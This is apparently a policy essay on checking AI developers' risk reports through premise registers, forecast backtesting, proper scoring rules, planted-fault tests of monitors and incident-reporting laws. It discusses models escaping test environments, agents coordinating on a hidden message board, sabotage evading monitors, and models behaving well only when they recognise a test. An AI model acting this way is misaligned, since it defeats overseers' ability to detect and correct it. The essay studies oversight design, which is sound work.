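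A developer that had to rule out the worst imaginable case could never release anything, because one can always imagine a model with every ability and no working safeguards causing a catastrophe. A scenario therefore needs a limit, whether on plausibility, the attacker's budget or the number of separate failures. Choosing the limit is partly a decision about how much risk to accept. Buhl, Sett and their co-authors describe a common approach in other industries, which forbids risks above one level, accepts those below a lower level, and requires the operator to reduce those in between as far as is reasonably practicable. Clymer, Gabrieli and their co-authors add that the acceptable probability should be lower for worse harms. Under these rules, a release doesn't depend only on the most extreme scenario, although people will still disagree about where to set the limits.

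Detailed scenarios could also help attackers, especially in biology and cybersecurity. Developers can usually publish the harm, the duration, the expiry conditions and the general type of safeguard that fails, while keeping the technical steps private. Barrett, Bloomfield and their co-authors suggest that developers say when they are withholding evidence, explain what part it plays in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. But the public would then have to trust people who have seen more than it has, as with METR's redacted review of Anthropic.

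### Who should set the severity

Developers know their models best and can update a scenario fastest, but they have a commercial reason to choose a mild one. Google DeepMind researchers have written that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and that society should decide it. This is reasonable, but somebody still has to choose a number. Barrett, Bloomfield and their co-authors think the developer must choose it when society has not.

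A regulator could apply the same minimum to every developer, which would make their results comparable and remove some of the advantage of choosing a mild case. Buhl and colleagues note that in industries that use safety cases, regulators usually set the safety objectives and companies choose how to show they have met them. But regulators have less expertise and information than AI developers, and companies can gain too much influence over regulators. Rules can also become outdated, as OFHEO's did.

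An independent body could write scenarios without having to sell a model or defend an earlier rule. It would need access to the models and funding that doesn't depend on pleasing the companies it tests. The work is feasible when there are only a small number of developers to cover. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, although that was one round of comments on published material.

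The job is probably best divided among the regulator, an independent body and developers. The regulator should set the minimum harm, duration, attacker's budget and allowance for unlisted routes, and have the legal power to revise them every year. The independent body should draft the common scenarios, as the European Systemic Risk Board does for Europe's banks, and write the risk cases. Developers should add scenarios based on their own models' weaknesses, because the common scenarios will miss some of those weaknesses. They should also be allowed to make the common scenarios harsher, but not milder.

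## How to validate severe scenarios for AI

Once a developer has written a precise scenario, it can test whether the scenario is severe enough by checking the claims that its conclusion depends on. Most of those claims can turn out to be false without anyone getting hurt. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens isn't a practical test, since it would take about 300 years without one to show that the yearly risk is below 1%.

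### What can fail before a catastrophe

Some of these claims are premises, for example that a test environment is cut off from the internet, that monitoring would detect sabotage, or that no model will exceed a certain level of ability before the next report. A test or a search of the records can refute such a premise within weeks.

Others concern intermediate quantities, such as the share of traffic that filters check or the time staff take to act on an alert. These can get worse long before a serious incident, and a developer can measure them as often as it likes.

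Near misses also carry information, because a catastrophe usually needs several safeguards to fail and a near miss is a case where only some of them did. As a rough calculation,

catastrophes per year = near misses per year × chance that the remaining safeguards fail

Suppose a developer expects one model a year to escape from a test environment, and thinks the remaining safeguards would fail to contain an escape one time in 1,000. The risk of an uncontained escape is then 0.1% a year. If ten models escape in a year, the estimate should rise to about 1%, even if all ten escapes were harmless. But counting escapes only tests the estimate of how often models escape. The 1 in 1,000 failure rate is a judgement, and it could be far too low if a single cause can disable several safeguards at once.

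All of these checks can refute a risk assessment more easily than they can confirm it. If isolation fails, any argument that relied on it needs to be redone, but even after a year in which every premise holds, there could still be a route to harm that nobody listed.

### A register of premises

A developer should write its premises down before the period they cover, each with a probability or range, a date, and the evidence that would refute it. A register might look like this, with invented figures:

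| Premise | Probability or range | Check by | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test can reach the internet | 99% | 30 June | One connection to an outside address |
| Filters check every chat, including contractors' | 95% | 31 March | Any unfiltered chat in the traffic records |
| Staff pause a test within 30 minutes of a severe alert they can't explain | 90% | The May drill | A longer delay |
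| Share of planted sabotage that monitors flag | 70–90% | 30 April | A share outside the range |
| Best model's score on a test of research ability | 60–75% | 30 June | A score outside the range |

Isolation, filter coverage and the response to alerts each failed at least once in 2026. Without stated probabilities, nobody can tell whether the developers were overconfident or unlucky. A developer that rates each of 50 independent premises 98% likely to hold should expect one to fail. If the ratings were accurate, five or more would fail only about 0.3% of the time, so five failures would almost certainly mean the ratings were too high.

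Each entry should also name the conclusions that depend on it, so that readers know what to reconsider if it fails. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already requires part of this. Developers must update their report when a condition they said would undermine it occurs, but they don't have to attach probabilities or dates to these conditions, so nobody can count how often their premises hold.

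A developer could fill its register with safe premises and leave out the doubtful ones. Outside reviewers should check the register against the risk report and add any missing claim that the conclusion depends on. They should also keep a copy of the register so that the developer can't quietly edit an entry later. For sensitive entries, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. When the developer later reveals the entry, readers can use the hash to confirm that it is the original.

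### Twenty ranges

Suppose a developer publishes twenty 90% ranges for quantities it will measure over the next six months. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the measured value and the outcomes are independent, there is about a 32% chance of three or more misses, so three misses are no reason to doubt the ranges. The chance of six or more is only about 1%.

One way to adapt the bank traffic-light rule to these numbers is to count up to three misses as green, four or five as yellow, and six or more as red. An honest developer would then fall outside the green zone 13% of the time, close to the 11% for a bank with a correct model.

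| True coverage | Green (0–3 misses) | Yellow (4–5) | Red (6 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as promised) | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| 80% | 41% | 39% | 20% |
| 70% | 11% | 31% | 58% |

Twenty ranges are enough to catch gross overconfidence but often too few to catch a milder kind. A developer whose ranges miss twice as often as promised still has a 41% chance of a green result. Pooling two rounds helps. Nine or more misses out of 40 would happen about 1.5% of the time if the ranges had the promised 90% coverage, and 41% of the time if they covered only 80%.

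These figures assume the misses are independent, but one cause can produce several. If models improve faster than expected, the developer may underestimate their scores on hacking, biology and research all at once. Suppose the twenty ranges form four groups of five, and the ranges in a group either all miss or all hold. An honest developer then has five or more misses 34% of the time, compared with 4% if the ranges are independent. Six or more misses happen 5% of the time instead of 1%. Having no misses is also weaker evidence, because it happens 66% of the time instead of 12%.

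Six misses with one cause are therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than six unrelated ones. They may be just as bad for safety, because several protections based on those ranges could prove too weak at the same time. The developer should state in the register, before results are known, which ranges are likely to miss together. Otherwise it could blame a shared cause after every bad result.

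### Consequences fixed in advance

Banks know beforehand what a given number of exceedances will cost them. A similar rule for AI developers could work like this:

- Green: no change.
- Yellow: the developer explains each miss and makes its next ranges 1.3 times as wide.
- Red: it makes its next ranges 1.6 times as wide. Before it releases a more capable model, outside reviewers also re-examine every conclusion that relied on a range that missed.

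The multipliers come from the bell curve. A range that contains 80% of outcomes has to be made about 1.3 times as wide to contain 90%, and one that contains 70% has to be made about 1.6 times as wide. Wider ranges require stronger safeguards if the developer must prepare for their dangerous end. For example, if the top of the range for a model's hacking score rises from 75% to 85%, the developer needs safeguards adequate for a model scoring 85%.

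If most of the misses fall in one declared group, the developer should widen that group's ranges and leave the others unchanged. The developer should carry out the re-examination either way.

A single failure of a premise like isolation should stop the activity until the developer has restored the protection and rewritten the argument. Counting failures is the wrong approach here, because a developer shouldn't be allowed three without consequence. Stopping at the first failure would have halted OpenAI's test in June 2026, when staff found the agents' message board.

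### Scoring a range

Penalizing misses rewards vague or very wide ranges. A developer that predicts a test score between 0% and 100% can never miss, so it would always be in the green zone. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) explains how to remove this incentive with proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe.

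For a range from l to u and an outcome x, their interval score is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside the range)

Lower scores are better. α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range, so a 90% range has an α of 0.1 and a multiplier of 20. Its score is its width plus 20 times the distance from the range to the outcome, which is zero if the range contains the outcome.

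Suppose a developer's forecast of a model's test score follows a bell curve with a mean of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10. The 90% range is then about 44 to 76.

| Range | S if the result is 60 | S if the result is 80 | Average S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 to 68 | 16 | 256 | 64 |
| 44 to 76 | 32 | 112 | 41 |
| 28 to 92 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The widest range scores best if the result is 80, but the honest range scores best over many forecasts. Raising the top of a range by one point always adds 1 to the score, but it removes 20 points of penalty if the result is higher still. Raising it is therefore worthwhile only while the chance of a higher result is more than 1 in 20. The same applies at the bottom, so the best range leaves a 5% chance of a result above it and a 5% chance of one below. This is why scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* says that proper rules "encourage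 honest predictions, and discourage hedging".

A regulator should use the score alongside the count of misses. The function *interval_score*, in the programming language R, can report the penalty for width separately from the penalties for misses, which would show whether a developer had reached the green zone by setting overly wide ranges. Scores for different quantities need a common scale. The regulator could, for example, divide each score by the width of a simple trend forecast's range, as long as it fixes that width beforehand.

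Yes-or-no premises need a different proper scoring rule, such as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the premise holds and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a premise has a 90% chance of holding, a developer that says 90% scores 0.09 on average, while one that says 50% to stay vague scores 0.25. Words such as "low" can't be scored, so reviewers should treat a premise without a number as unsupported. Otherwise, developers will use words to avoid being scored.

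A proper score encourages honest forecasts only if the forecaster cares mainly about the score, and a developer may gain far more from an early release than it loses from a bad score. Outside forecasters should therefore publish ranges for the same quantities. A developer whose ranges repeatedly score worse than theirs would then have to justify relying on its own.

### Evidence the developer doesn't control

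Somebody also has to check whether a premise held, and the developer has an interest in the answer. Outside reviewers with access can examine the systems directly. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, though a test this limited can't show that the rest is sound.

Testers can measure a detection rate by planting faults, because they know how many they planted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents attempted hidden side tasks alongside ordinary ones while another model tried to detect the side tasks. Detection depended on the relative strength of the two models, so a developer should repeat such a test whenever it gets a stronger agent.

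The detection rate also helps to estimate how many real incidents went unnoticed. If monitors flag 40 of 50 planted sabotage attempts, they catch about 80%. If they have flagged four real incidents, the best guess is that there were five and they missed one. With only 50 planted attempts, the true detection rate could be from about 66% to 90%, and real sabotage may be harder to spot than the planted kind.

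Retrospective searches of logs can find incidents that the monitors missed at the time, as Anthropic's did. These searches cover real activity, but the developer usually runs them and decides what to look for. Checking a random sample of the records a search discarded hardly helps. Anthropic's widened search left about 472 million records without a closer look. If a reviewer read 3,000 of those at random and found nothing, up to 0.1% of them, or about 472,000 records, could still be incidents. Hiding 100 realistic incidents in the logs and counting how many the search finds would be more informative.

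Incident databases combine reports from many developers, so they can reveal a type of failure that each company has seen only once. But companies choose much of what they report, and a database rarely records how many tests or tasks went well. So if reports double, models may have become more dangerous, or companies may be using them twice as much.

These sources work best together. Planting faults tests whether the monitors work, searching the logs shows what they missed, and a reviewer can check that the developer did both properly.

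### When the model knows it is a test

A further problem with planted sabotage by a model is that the model may recognise the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which it does 90% of the time. In 3,000 tests, it will misbehave about three times instead of 30. If it recognises every test, it will never misbehave during testing, and more tests of the same kind won't help. METR raised this concern in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur.

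Many tests that use planted faults don't depend on the model's choices, so a model that recognises tests can't distort their results. Testers can send harmless traffic from a supposedly isolated environment to see whether anything blocks it, switch off a filter to see how soon somebody notices, or send staff a false alert. They have to plant such faults carefully, because a network connection opened for a drill could become a real escape route.

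When a test depends on the model's behaviour, a developer can vary how much the task looks like a test, as Anthropic did with an early version of Opus 4.8. The register could include a range for how much the behaviour changes. Records of real work are the best comparison, because the model had less reason to think it was being tested.

### Redactions and access

Outside reviewers generally see only what the developer agrees to show them, and the public sees less. METR (2025) judged the redactions in Anthropic's pilot risk report justified on balance. For its review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that the public version left out, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

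In its pilot study of four developers in early 2026, METR did not give the companies a veto over the final report, but they could redact or anonymise their own information, or leave the study silently before approving any of it for publication. METR says it depends on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this made it slower to challenge redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. According to METR's website, developers also give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A reviewer that could lose these relationships and this access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

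Two simple changes would reduce the problem. Reviewers could name all the participants at the start, so that a company couldn't leave unnoticed. They could also publish how many premises held and how many ranges missed the outcome, even when the entries are secret. The public would learn a good deal about a developer's judgement from knowing that 16 of its 20 ranges contained the outcome, while rivals and attackers would learn very little.

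The European code gives evaluators more protection. Developers that sign it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. A model is exempt if it counts as similarly safe to one the developer has already assessed. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. However, they still write the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

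### What the law supplies

Three US states and the European Union require information that could support these checks.

| | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside check | Duty to compare past risk statements with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | No required audit | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | No required audit | None |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Annual audit from 2028 | None |
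| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent evaluators and the European Commission | None, though the safety margin must allow for past accuracy |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model, or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

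The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, as does Illinois, and it excludes most near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the test for deception. The European code is broader. It requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and they may have to update their risk report after a near miss.

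By default, California and New York also collect summaries every three months of developers' assessments of the risk from using their own models internally. Officials could compare these with later incidents, but neither state requires them to, and both keep the summaries and the incident reports confidential. New York's regulator might be able to go further, because the law gives it the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

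Only Illinois requires independent audits of large developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can see unredacted documents, and their pay can't depend on the result. They check whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and met the law's other requirements, including a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor may therefore have to look at some past statements. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer could make honest forecasts that were wrong every year and still pass.

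The European code comes closest to requiring a backtest. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and anyone with access to it could score it later. Developers must also update a risk report if new evidence suggests that it was materially inaccurate. These updates reveal failures, but a backtest also requires counting the statements that proved accurate.

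*GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the code's 29 signatories. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers. In July, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Commission's AI Office discussed supplementing pre-release tests with information about how models behave in the real world. Neither the power to evaluate models nor this discussion requires anyone to check old risk statements.

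Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring each risk report to begin with the previous register and the result of every entry. They should keep the good-faith exemption, because developers fined for every honest miss would have good reason to stop making forecasts that anyone could check. Wider ranges and closer review suit honest mistakes better, and fines should be reserved for developers that conceal a result or change an entry afterwards.
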